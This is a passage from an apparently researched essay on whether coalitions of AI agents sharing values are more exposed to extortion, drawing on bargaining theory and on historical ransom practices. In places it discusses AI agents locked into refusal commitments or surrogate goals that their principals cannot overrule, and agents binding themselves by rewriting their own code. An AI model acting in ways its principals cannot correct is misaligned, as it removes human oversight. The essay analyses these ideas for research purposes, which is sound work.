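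The landowner could use this method to break up a boycott. In an example from *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024), a lecture on how to get people to act together, two people each lose 2 if they alone accept an offer, and 1 if both accept. They could be members who have promised to boycott the landowner, if breaking the promise damages a member's reputation more when the other keeps it. The landowner pays the first member 2, which is enough whatever the second does. The second then has only 1 to lose, so she pays him 1. Paying each member 1 could also work, but only if each expected the other to accept.

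In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) examined what happens if the party making the offers must treat everyone alike. In Halac's example, a landowner who wanted to be sure of breaking the boycott would then have to pay each member 2, for a total of 4 instead of 3. A coalition could impose something similar by requiring any member who receives special terms to share them with the rest.

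Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, doubt that members could resist an outsider even if they agreed on the best joint response. In their model, each person's position without a deal is better the more people remain free of one. The outsider first offers good terms to several people at once. With fewer people left free, it then approaches the rest one at a time with much worse terms, close to the least they could ever have had without a deal. If it can return to the same person repeatedly, the group can sometimes delay it but must eventually give in. Ray notes in *Principal-Agent Relationships*, a page summarizing his own work, that the model rules out coordination failure. The members' problem is that they cannot bind themselves to reject the early, generous offers.

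Secrecy can work against the threatener. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) found in *Private contracting with externalities* that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone sees them, but not when each person sees only their own and assumes, even after a surprising offer, that the others got the expected offers. Tom pays because he knows the gang has put Maria first. If AI agents automatically passed on every message they received, the gang wouldn't have to tell him. AI agents may also reason through many more steps than people do, so that announcing a ranking would be enough.

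### Embargoes and the members who break them

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem with the rulers of foreign ports. A ruler could promise to protect merchants and then seize the goods of a few of them. According to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a book chapter on merchant guilds, a victim's refusal to return was enough to deter a ruler only while trade was small. Once many merchants visited a port, any one merchant's future taxes were worth less to the ruler than the goods he could seize. Deterring him then required that he expect merchants he had not harmed to stay away too.

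Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribis, a group of Jewish traders, a 10% tariff instead of the 5% that Islamic law specified. They responded by sending their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he removed the extra tariff.

But an embargo tempts merchants to break it, because when few still come to trade, each is worth more to the ruler, who then has good reason to treat them well. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) concludes that merchant guilds developed the features needed to solve this problem and so allowed trade to expand. On this account, a guild had to coordinate the embargo and punish members who broke it. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues instead that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to discipline their members.

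If they are right, a coalition of AI agents might need less internal discipline than the older account suggests, but it would still have to control who joins. The ruler also wanted the merchants' trade, which gave them an advantage that many targets of extortion lack. A ransomware gang, for example, doesn't trade with its victims, so they can't hurt it with an embargo.

A group may be able to hold out without a formal organisation if its members can see who gives in. In *Coordination Without Organization*, Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy ran an experiment with employers in 183 local labour markets in rural India. When other workers could see their choice, 1.8% of farm workers would accept a job below the going wage, compared with 26% when others could not see it. So members of a coalition may benefit from seeing one another's payments, even though seeing one another's threats can help the gang.

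### Would the members go through with it?

The 84% figure assumes that the landowner is sure the members will retaliate. Once she has drained the marsh, punishing her will not bring it back, so a promise to retaliate is inherently implausible, as Ellsberg argued threats are. If the members lose $1 for every $2 of damage they inflict, $40,000 of retaliation will cost them $20,000, or $20 each, on top of the $10 each already lost with the marsh. Every member would rather leave the retaliation to the others. Baumann describes measures against extortion in general as a public good subject to this free-riding problem, although those most vulnerable to threats have more reason to contribute.

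If the landowner thinks there is only a 10% chance that the members will act, her break-even probability falls to 45%. But if the members make retaliation certain, refusing would cost each of them $30 instead of $10, so they might pay her up to $30,000 to avoid that cost.

| What the landowner expects | Her demand | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | $10,000 | 24% |
| A 10% chance of $40,000 in retaliation | $10,000 | 45% |
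| Certain retaliation of $40,000 | $10,000 | 84% |
| Certain retaliation of $40,000 | $30,000 | 60% |

The members still do much better in all three cases with retaliation than in the case without it. But if she drains the marsh anyway, they lose three times as much as they would have by doing nothing.

Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. That may be true of people, who get angry, but an AI agent will punish a threatener even when this harms its principal only if someone has given it that disposition. Baumann also warns that preparing strong counterthreats can look just like preparing threats, and that a willingness to use them may escalate a conflict. If a coalition of agents built up the means to hurt any landowner, honest landowners would worry too.

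A coalition expects more threats, which gives it one reason to retaliate that a single member usually lacks. Each threat costs the members $10,000 in total, either in payments or in harm, so spending $20,000 on retaliation is worthwhile if it prevents more than two later threats.

### Who is watching

The threatener may also have a reputation to build. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares extortion with brinkmanship, which means demanding better terms in a deal and threatening to wreck it otherwise, even if that hurts both sides.

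Suppose someone tries each of these on twenty people. If one of them resists the extorter, she can punish him to frighten the other nineteen. She may want somebody to resist, since one punishment could secure nineteen payments. With demands of $8, those payments are worth $152, so a punishment that costs her $5 is worthwhile if it makes each of the others 3.3 percentage points more likely to pay. A reputation for wrecking deals instead drives the other nineteen away, because they can deal with somebody else.

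An extorter with other victims in mind may therefore attack a lone target that has resolved never to give in, even knowing that it will refuse. Armstrong thinks the incentives reverse when there is one target and many possible extorters. The target has good reason to refuse, even if refusing brings it great harm, because giving in would encourage other extorters. The extorter has no other targets to impress, so it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. When there are many targets and many extorters, Armstrong finds the outcome hard to predict.

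If twenty targets make one joint decision, they become a single target, and the extorter has no other targets to intimidate by punishing them. This is perhaps the best argument that pooling protects a coalition, but it works only if the coalition includes most of the people she might threaten next. If she could move on to nineteen other coalitions, she would gain as much by making an example of this one as by punishing a single person. The landowner has nothing left to threaten once she has drained her only marsh, but a gang that can attack any computer network will nearly always have someone else to threaten.

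### A shared stake without a joint decision

People who care about the same marsh but decide separately get little of this protection. Suppose one of them is rich and would pay $5,000 by herself to save it. The landowner sends her a demand, and she pays. Other landowners upstream hear about it and send demands too. The other 999 people might have preferred to refuse the first demand, but they had no say in it, and they now face more threats to the marsh. Free-riding protected them only while nobody cared enough to pay alone. They could still pressure her, as the Indian farm workers seem to do with one another, but only if they found out about the payment.

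Even copies of one AI model, which tend to make the same choice, won't necessarily refuse to pay. If the gang threatens the files of 1,000 principals and each copy compares only its own principal's $8 and $10, all 1,000 will pay. To refuse, each copy would have to reason as though it were choosing for all of them, or the principals would have to agree on a rule and give it to every copy.

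## The view that exposure depends on how the coalition is bound to respond

A fund of $10,000 tempts the landowner only if she thinks the members might hand it over, and a boycott worries her only if she thinks they would go through with it. On the third view, these expectations matter far more than the amount a coalition has pooled. A million people who cannot pay a ransom are a less attractive target than one person who always pays. On this view, a coalition should care most about whether it can bind itself to refuse before a threatener binds herself to follow through.

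### Who is bound, and who knows about it

In Clifton's threat game, carrying out a threat after a refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by 2. If the threatener is free to drop the threat, a rational target will expect it to do so and refuse, so the threatener has no reason to make the threat.

Game theorists call this outcome subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. An outcome in which the target gives in to a threat is not subgame perfect, because it depends on the threatener planning to carry out the threat after a refusal, when it would rather not. Clifton therefore concludes that rational agents who meet only once and cannot bind themselves never carry out threats.

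The result changes if the threatener can give up the option of dropping the threat. The landowner might hand control of her sluice gates to a program that she cannot switch off and that will drain the marsh on Friday unless the money arrives. The target must then choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it pays. But the result changes back if the target had already given up the option of paying and the threatener knew this. The threatener can then only lose 2 or leave the target alone. A refusal commitment is a binding promise, made before any threat, not to give in.

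| Who is bound beforehand | What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener, to follow through | Threat and payment | −5 | 5 |
| The target, to refuse, and the threatener knows | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both, and neither knew about the other | Refusal and harm | −10 | −2 |

The stakes are the same in all four rows. The results would not change if the target were a coalition and every figure were a thousand times larger, which is the main argument for the third view.

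The last row also shows why a secret commitment to refuse is useless. It can't deter a threatener who doesn't know about it, so it can only raise the loss from 5 to 10.

The members lose less by refusing the landowner than by retaliating. Punishing her would cost them $20,000 on top of losing the marsh, while refusing her means losing only the marsh, and nothing if she never writes. But the commitment to refuse works only if she believes it, and how sure she must be depends on the size of the coalition. She writes if she thinks the chance that the members would pay is above her break-even probability, which is 24% for a fund of $10,000 but only 2.5% for one of $100,000. A refusal commitment can therefore still deter her after pooling, but only if she is much surer that the members will keep it.

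Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when others believe it will be kept. That belief is hard to earn. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitments between AI agents, points out that contracts leave some cases out and cost money to enforce, and that a reputation helps only if others can observe one's behaviour accurately. Governments have also paid for hostages after promising never to do so.

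### The race to commit

If the result depends on who is bound first, each side has a reason to commit before the other. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Clifton's version, nobody gains or loses if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. Going straight is therefore the better choice for a driver who thinks the other has less than a 10% chance of going straight.

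In a game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve. But if both drivers do this at once, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay on how such commitments could go wrong between AI systems, argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

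Extortion differs from Chicken in a way that favours the threatener. If the landowner binds herself without knowing what the members have done, she gains 5 if they are free to pay and loses 2 if they are bound, so the risk is worth taking unless she thinks the chance that they are bound is above 5/7 (about 71%). The members gain nothing by binding themselves unless she finds out in time, and they lose far more than she does if both sides are bound.

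According to *The Commitment Races problem*, moving first in such a race depends on which commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own choice, more than on timing. An agent that never opens the landowner's letter can still act as though it had moved first. Staying uninformed is hard for a coalition, because it would have to keep the news from every member with a say in the decision. It also needs time to agree on a rule, while the landowner can decide alone. But the coalition can publish one commitment that covers every landowner, including those who have not yet thought of threatening it.

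### Why reading each other's code does not settle it

AI agents might be able to make commitments that people can't, by showing one another their code. In a program game, introduced by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Tennenholtz applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by betraying a cooperator. In Clifton's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

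*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this program is brittle because it needs an exact match. Later versions cooperate with any program they can prove will cooperate in return, however it is written.

These programs work because both players would gladly accept mutual cooperation. The landowner and the coalition have no such outcome, because she wants to be paid and they want to be left alone. Suppose her program reads theirs and makes a threat only if theirs would pay. The coalition can then avoid the threat by submitting a program that always refuses. But if she foresees this, she can submit a program that makes the threat without reading theirs and carries it out if they don't pay. A coalition program that reads hers will detect this commitment and pay. Each side therefore wants to submit a program that ignores the other's and have the other's program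 respond to it.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 essay on bargaining between AI systems, concludes that if both sides avoid responding to each other's demands, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Being more intelligent does not remove the problem, because each side's best choice still depends on what it expects the other to do.

Results on program games also suggest that exposure depends on how the coalition is bound to respond. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarise results showing that players who can commit to programs that read each other's code can sustain almost any outcome, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. In the threat game, the target can guarantee that it loses no more than 5 by always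 paying, and the threatener can guarantee itself 0 by never making a threat. Both an outcome with no threat and one in which the target pays 5 meet this condition, so the ability to read code makes either possible but doesn't determine which occurs.

Real code also falls short of the ideal. An agent may be unable to inspect all of another agent's code, or the other agent's owner may change the code after the inspection, as *Conditional Recall* points out. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical. In Clifton's example, two robots play by pressing buttons. Each can check what the other's program outputs, but not whether that output actually moves the other's finger.

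One natural proposal is for everyone to commit to a fair demand and to reject other demands more often the more unfair they are. For extortion, that could mean paying just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable. If the 1,000 members pay one time in five, the landowner expects to collect $2,000 and spend $2,400, so she should not make the threat. But this works only if she bases her decision on their policy. If she committed to the threat without considering their policy, the members lose the marsh four times out of five. The 2023 essay raises this objection to fair policies in general, and questions whether all capable agents will come to reason about bargaining in the same way.

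*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, was more optimistic. It argued that an agent could escape the other side's influence by committing without first simulating that side. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving a narrower hope that a slight clash between two sides' commitments need not end in disaster.

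### Giving threateners something else to aim at

A refusal commitment does the most damage when it fails to deter a threat, because the threatener then carries it out. Another proposal tries to make this failure harmless by having the target give its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that is worthless to the target but that the agent defends as if it mattered. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the added goal to a honeypot, a decoy that draws attackers away from what is valuable.

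In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of Alice's hostile advertisements, Bob can tell his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Clifton adds such a goal to the threat game, with separate payoffs for the target and for the agent that represents it:

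| Outcome | Target | Target's agent | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent gives in to a threat against the true goal | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Agent refuses, and the threatener harms the true goal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Agent gives in to a threat against the surrogate | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Agent refuses, and the threatener harms the surrogate | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

The agent would lose 10 by its own standards in either case, so it gives in equally often to both threats. The threatener earns as much from a payment whichever goal it threatens, but if the agent refuses, the threatener loses 1.9 for a threat against the surrogate instead of 2. That slightly smaller loss gives the threatener a reason to choose the surrogate, and the target loses nothing when the surrogate is attacked.

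A target that gives in to three threats in ten loses an average of 1.5 in ransom and 7 in harm per threat. With a surrogate, it would lose only the 1.5. The threatener would also lose less by following through, so threats would break even if the target gave in 27.5% of the time, rather than 28.6%. A surrogate can therefore attract a few extra threats.

A surrogate goal reduces the harm when threats fail, but the target still pays ransom as often as before, so a target that always gives in would gain nothing from it. Leaving ransoms unchanged is also part of its appeal. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, committing never to give in harms the threatener, whereas a surrogate goal does not. Alice, the threatener, therefore has no reason to hurry to commit before Bob, the target, adopts one, and Bob doesn't need to judge which of them is in the stronger position.

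One problem is that the target has to set the price of the surrogate without knowing the threatener's costs. Suppose the members guess that draining the marsh would cost the landowner $500, and offer burning $490 as the surrogate. If draining would cost her only $300, she will still threaten to drain it. The members could lower the surrogate to $100, but that would help a landowner for whom draining would cost $2,000. Her break-even probability would fall from 33% to 21%, so she would threaten a coalition that pays 25% of the time, when she would otherwise have left it alone.

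*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem for costs that only the threatener knows, such as damage to its reputation or third parties' reactions. These could differ greatly between the two threats, since neighbours might shun someone who drained a marsh but hardly notice someone who burned her own money. The essay *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles. Clifton also warns that an agent might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, and give up more each time to make the newest one the most attractive target.

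The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about the surrogate. In Clifton's table, the target loses 5 if its agent gives in to a surrogate threat and nothing if it refuses, so once the landowner has threatened to burn her money, the members would like to tell their agent to ignore her. If she expects them to do that, she will threaten the marsh instead. The surrogate therefore works only if the members cannot overrule their agent after she makes a threat.

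### What the members have to agree on

A single principal can choose a refusal commitment or a surrogate goal on its own, but a coalition's members have to agree on one, and they may want different things. Suppose that always paying would bring one threat a year and cost each member $10. A commitment to refuse would stop some of the threats, but a few landowners would not learn of the commitment or would not believe it, and would carry out their threats. A member who loses $10 each time a threat is carried out prefers refusal if it stops any threats at all. A downside-focused member, who loses $50 each time, prefers refusal only if it stops more than four in five. If refusal would stop half the threats, the first member would prefer to refuse and the second would prefer to pay.

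The coalition's members could compromise by refusing most demands and giving in to a few. But a larger coalition has a lower break-even probability, so it can do less to satisfy members who can't bear to see a threat carried out.

Members may also disagree about what would happen without a rule. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this can block an agreement even when everyone could make it binding. If both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves, because each expects to do better without one. Either driver may also pretend to expect this to get a better deal. Similarly, a member who is sure that no landowner will ever write has reason to reject a burdensome commitment, and a member who is less sure can pretend to be certain to avoid the burden.

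Their answer is to look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave everyone at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. In one example, a substitute for Chicken reduces each driver's loss in a crash from 9 to 2 and makes no outcome worse for anyone. Each choice remains as attractive relative to the others as it was before, so the drivers should choose as they would have in the original game. They can therefore accept the change without agreeing on what those choices would have been.

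Surrogate goals are a special case of this, so a coalition may find them easier to adopt than a refusal commitment. A working surrogate doesn't change the share of demands the coalition would have paid, but it removes the harm from the refusals. The downside-focused member described earlier, who lost an average of $5 a year in ransom and $25 in harm, would lose only the $5. Members who disagree about when to pay can all accept a surrogate.

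The members must choose the same surrogate, and it must be worthless to all of them. If half the members' agents cared about burnt money and the other half about some meaningless statue, the landowner would have to threaten both to put pressure on everyone. She could do that with a single threat to the marsh, so she might go back to threatening it.

Outsiders must also believe that everyone with access to the money is bound. Suppose that any one of twenty agents can release the fund's $10,000, and the landowner thinks each has a 98% chance of being bound to refuse. If these chances are independent, she will put the chance that at least one agent is free to pay at 33%, well above her break-even probability of 24%. If she instead thinks each agent has a 99% chance of being bound, the figure falls to 18%, which is enough to deter her. With a fund of $100,000, she would have to put each agent's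 chance at about 99.9% to be deterred.

The coalition can do much better by requiring all twenty agents to approve any ransom, especially if the agents differ from one another. A single agent that is bound to refuse can then block the payment, so the landowner gets the money only if none of the twenty is really bound. That is extremely unlikely if the agents are independent. If they are copies of one model, it could be as likely as a flaw in a single copy, because whatever persuades one to pay may persuade them all.

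### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

A coalition might try to get everyone, not just itself, to adopt a rule for dividing gains that does not reward threats. Some well-known rules do reward them, including the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It is based on hypothetical contests between every possible pair of opposing coalitions into which the parties could split, with each side trying to maximise its own total minus the other's. The results determine what everyone receives. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, an essay on such rules, points out that this rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. If one of two parties gains a new option that it does not care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule gives it $500. By the same arithmetic, a landowner who can spend $500 to destroy a marsh worth $10,000 to a coalition would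 receive $4,750. The essay suggests starting instead from what each side would actually want to do if the talks failed. The landowner would leave the marsh alone, so she would get nothing for sparing it.

The essay presents this as a possible way forward but leaves two problems open. There can be many such starting points, with no obvious way to choose between them. With many parties, it is also unclear what a coalition could achieve alone, because that depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, fight one another or act separately. Commitments cause a further difficulty. If the landowner has already signed a contract that fines her for leaving the marsh wet, she really would want to drain it after failed talks. The rule would then reward the kind of contrived threat that Elhauge's test is meant to catch.

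### Commitments that help the other side or turn out badly

Anything that makes a refusal credible could also make a threat credible. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use" for this reason, and warn that it could enable extortion and leave people no way to reverse a decision when the stakes are high. Clifton worries that even research on commitment might make threats more effective and more common.

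In Clifton's threat game, the target does as well when nobody can commit as when it commits first. If the target already trusts the threatener to behave rationally, better commitment tools cannot improve its payoff and could reduce it by 5. But people and organisations already make credible threats without special technology, by building a reputation or by attacking in anger, so keeping such tools from everyone would not make targets safe.

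Society could instead allow some commitments and not others. Clifton observes that the law typically doesn't let a threatener ask to be locked up if he fails to carry out his threat. A court could enforce a charity's promise never to pay ransoms but void a landowner's contract to drain a marsh. An agent that can bind itself by changing its own code may not need a court, which would make such a policy harder to enforce.

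Seeing one another's commitments also helps both sides. A driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see him do it. But Clifton notes that a country watching another closely may discover a dangerous device before it is ready to use. Close monitoring would help a coalition most if it revealed that a threatener was about to bind herself, while there was still time to publish a refusal.

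A commitment made early may also be a mistake. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have different standards of fairness for what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted. A coalition that swore never to pay anyone to leave a marsh alone might similarly have to turn away an honest farmer who was about to plant wheat there and would have accepted a fair price not to.

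More flexible commitments could avoid some of these mistakes. Clifton suggests that an agent might commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular split of what is in dispute, though this fails if the two sides have different splits in mind. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that bargain as they otherwise would but renegotiate if the result would be bad for both. With such programs, a landowner and a coalition that were both bound could settle on something less wasteful than draining the marsh.

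But the landowner might refuse to take part. The 2023 essay on bargaining describes a similar case, in which one agent might refuse because it expects its opponent to demand more once conflict becomes less harmful. If the members no longer feared for the marsh, they might reject her demands more often. They could promise not to, but she would have to verify how they would have behaved if the marsh were still at risk, which is harder than checking what they do now.

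### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Under the theory, a coalition could be very exposed to extortion or almost immune to it, depending on numbers that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. There is evidence about some of these numbers in how people have acted when others threatened something they cared about.

The view that a coalition is a richer target gains support if people who share a concern for a captive pay more for his release than others would, and kidnappers know it. The other two views depend more on whether refusing deters threats. If kidnappers take as many captives from groups that refuse to pay as from groups that pay, refusal may save money but leads to deaths, and a coalition would need another form of protection.

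Even if refusing to pay would deter extortion, the policy doesn't help a group that can't keep to it. People who have promised not to pay may change their minds when they learn a captive's name, and if they usually do, the third view describes an option that few coalitions have. Separately, a common fund may raise ransoms because there is more money to demand, or keep them down because its manager can consider future victims as well as the current one. Ransom insurance can help show which happens.

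All of this evidence would come from people, who get frightened and angry and are hard to bind in advance. It may understate how useful refusal would be for AI agents if they keep commitments that people would break. It may also make pooling look safer than it is if AI agents give in to threats that people would ignore.

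## How communities of shared belief have paid ransoms or refused to pay

The closest human parallels to an AI coalition with shared values are groups united by a religion or a cause. Some raised ransoms together for centuries, while others tried to limit what their members paid or to refuse as a group. Nobody has found a comparable group that faced the same extorters but behaved differently, so these cases are better evidence of how shared money and shared rules work than of how many threats either one attracts or prevents.

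### The friars who bought captives in Algiers

Between the 16th and 19th centuries, corsairs based in North Africa seized ships and raided coasts around the Mediterranean. They sold their captives as slaves, many to buyers who hoped to collect a ransom. In Spain, most families gave their ransom money to one of two Catholic orders, the Trinitarians and the Mercedarians, whose friars sailed to Algiers to bargain. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) studies the records that royal notaries kept of 22 of these missions, which freed 4,680 people between 1575 and 1692.

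One of them was Juan Antonio Sandier of Valladolid, whom the friars freed in 1667 after 15 months. His ransom was 160 pesos. His family or friends had sent 50, and the rest came from alms collected in Valladolid's cathedral. On average, money sent for a particular captive made up about 40% of a mission's ransom funds, and alms and bequests made up the rest. So Spanish Catholics had a common fund for part of the money, and the friars decided for everyone when to pay. The shared stake was looser, because each family cared most about its own captive, while almsgivers cared about captive Christians in general.

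The Algerian government made the friars buy some of its own slaves at inflated prices before they could bargain with private owners. The fund attracted this demand, which had little to do with anyone's attachment to a captive.

Private owners had to guess what the friars would pay. They examined captives' bodies and belongings for signs of rank, and rewarded other captives for identifying the well-born. The friars interviewed every captive they could, partly to hide which ones they had come for, and had instructions to feign indifference to those they most wanted. This secrecy was only partly successful. Among 908 captives for whom the researchers could find the sum sent from home, each 1% increase in that sum was associated with a ransom about 0.5% higher, so a captive whose family sent twice as much cost about 41% more. In Selten's kidnapping model, the ransom rises in direct proportion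 to the family's loss. It may have risen more slowly in Algiers both because the owners were guessing and because alms made up part of what the friars could spend on each captive.

The friars could also bring the price down by waiting, since a buyer who waits seems to care less. Ambrus and colleagues estimated the effect of delay by using the distance from a captive's home to the ports and to Madrid and Seville, where the missions were based. News and money took longer to travel when the home was far away, and an owner in Algiers could not tell this kind of delay from hard bargaining. Simply comparing captives freed early with those freed late could have misled, because the friars may have left the less valued ones until last. Each extra year in captivity lowered the ransom by about 8%, while each extra year of age at capture lowered it by only about 1%, so ageing explains little of the fall.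 But missions came only about once every three years, so a friar who turned down a price usually left the captive in slavery for years.

The researchers then fitted a bargaining model to the records. In the model, an owner names a price each time a mission arrives and lowers it if the friars decline. The researchers estimated how the two sides divided the gains from each ransom, meaning the difference between a captive's value to the Spaniards and his value to his owner. They also simulated two other ways of selling.

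| How the owners sold captives | Owners' share | Spaniards' share | Lost to delay or failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, as they did | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| In bundles of ten (simulated) | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| With a single final offer (simulated) | 45% | 36% | 19% |

Owners would have gained most if they could have bound themselves to a single offer, as the third view predicts. The bundles are more relevant to a coalition. An owner can badly misjudge what one captive is worth to the buyers, but his errors partly cancel out over ten captives, so he can ask for something closer to the most the buyers would pay. A threat against something that 1,000 people value is a similar bundle. The landowner only needs to guess what the marsh is worth to members on average, which is easier than guessing what it is worth to any one of them. If AI agents let outsiders inspect their budgets and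 instructions, he wouldn't even need to guess.

This evidence concerns the price of captives, not how many were taken. The corsairs could sell people for their labour as well as for ransom, so they would have taken some captives even if nobody in Spain had paid. Estimating how many more they took because of the friars would require a comparison with a similar coast whose people never paid ransoms. The friars do not seem to have worried much about whether their payments led to more captures. As far as the researchers could tell, they tried to free as many of the captives they wanted as their money allowed. People making a joint decision can take future victims into account, but only if they want to.

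### A cap on what a community may pay

Jewish law did take future victims into account. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, forbids people to redeem captives for more than their value. The Talmud records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, and Sefaria's *Babylonian Talmud, Gittin 45* gives two possible reasons for the rule: high ransoms burden the community, or they encourage captors to take more people.

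The two reasons lead to different rules. A rule meant to limit the burden on the community only has to protect the common fund, so a rich man may spend his own money as he likes. A rule meant to avoid encouraging captors has to bind the rich man too, because captors do not care whose money they get. The rabbis tried to settle the question with the case of Levi bar Darga, who ransomed his daughter for 13,000 gold dinars. His payment suggests that only the burden on the community mattered. But the rabbi Abaye objected, in the passage translated in Sefaria's *Redeeming Captives*, that Levi may have acted against the Sages' wishes, in which case his payment is not evidence of what the rule allowed. Levi is like the rich marsh-lover who pays $5,000 by herself and brings more demands on everyone else. A coalition that limits only its common fund does not prevent these private payments.

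The Mishnah also forbids helping captives to escape. One rabbi explained that the captors would mistreat those who remained, which is again a harm to people other than the captive being helped.

A captive's value, according to the old Jewish Encyclopedia article reproduced on StudyLight, meant the price he would fetch as a slave or the price usually put on captives. Limiting ransoms to that value removes the special reward for attacking the community. Suppose a pirate can sell anyone he catches for 100 coins. If Jewish communities pay 300 for their own members, he earns 200 more by catching a Jew than by catching anybody else, so he has good reason to look for Jews. He has no such reason if they pay only 100. Refusing to pay anything would hardly deter him further, since he could still get 100 in the market, whereas offering the market price gets the community its member back if the pirate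 accepts.

But a cap at market value works only if there is another buyer. Nobody else would pay the landowner to leave the marsh wet or to drain it, so the market value of her threat is zero, and capping the payment at that value means refusing to pay.

The rule also had large exceptions. A man could give everything he owned to free himself or his wife. One teaching in the Talmud required a husband to pay up to ten times his wife's value the first time captors took her, and left the decision to him if it happened again. In later times the community had to pay whatever captors demanded for a learned man or a promising youth. This removed the cap for the captives the community valued most, so a captor who knew the law would know whom to take.

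Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, the leading rabbi in Germany, was such a captive. King Rudolf I imprisoned him in 1286, and he died in prison seven years later. According to Solomon Luria, a 16th-century rabbi, German Jews were willing to pay a huge ransom, which later accounts put at 20,000 or 23,000 marks. The exception for scholars allowed them to pay it, but Meir refused to let them because he feared that rulers would go on seizing scholars. *The Maharam of Rothenburg*, a page on a Jewish law website, says that his refusal ended the practice.

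This would be an impressive example of a successful refusal if it happened. But Judah ben Asher, whose father negotiated for Meir's release, gave a different account, quoted in 5TJT's *A Prisoner In Ensisheim*. He said the communities agreed to a large ransom, the king insisted that Judah's father guarantee it, and Meir died before they had collected the money. Emanuel (2017), in *Did Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg Refuse to Be Ransomed?*, suggests that the story of the refusal was originally about an unnamed 12th-century sage. The Mishnah's rule barred that sage's contemporaries from paying an exorbitant sum for his body, and later writers mistakenly attached the story to Meir. Emanuel says he can't prove this but considers it as convincing as the other ways of reconciling the two accounts.

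If Judah was right, the communities in the most famous refusal in Jewish history had agreed to pay. Even if Luria was right and the captive himself refused, the people who loved him wanted to pay, and their law allowed it. A coalition that writes exceptions into its commitment to refuse should expect the same problem. AI agents may be better than people at keeping to a rule, but that will not help much if the rule exempts whatever their principals value most.

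### Buying slaves to free them

A community that pays market price for captives still adds a buyer to the market. Such payments became a public controversy in the 1990s, during Sudan's civil war. Militias allied with the government raided villages in the south and took people as slaves, many of them Dinka women and children. Christian Solidarity International, a charity based in Switzerland, and several other groups bought captives' freedom with donations from churches, schools and individuals abroad. Critics, including UNICEF, said the money gave raiders a reason to take more people. The groups that paid replied that the raids were part of the government's war and would have happened anyway, and that the price of a captive had not gone up.

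Both sides could be partly right, because buying slaves' freedom can free some people while leading raiders to capture others. The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed these effects using supply and demand in a chapter of Appiah and Bunzl's *Buying Freedom*, a collection of essays on slave redemption. When redeemers start buying, the price rises. At the higher price, slave owners buy fewer people, as redeemers intend, but raiders capture more. Bunzl says in *Fusion* that he had feared freeing one slave might lead to the enslavement of more than one other person, until economists showed him he was mistaken. In most circumstances, buying the freedom of ten people causes at most ten others to be enslaved, and probably fewer.

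Two textbook examples from Macmillan illustrate this with numbers. In *Slave Redemption Works Best*, the number of captives is fixed, while in *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, raiders respond to the price. Both start with owners buying 1,000 slaves at $15 each.

| | Fixed number of captives | Raiders respond to the price |
|---|---|---|
| New price | $50 | $30 |
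| People the redeemers buy | 800 | 1,600 |
| People the owners buy | 200 | 600 |
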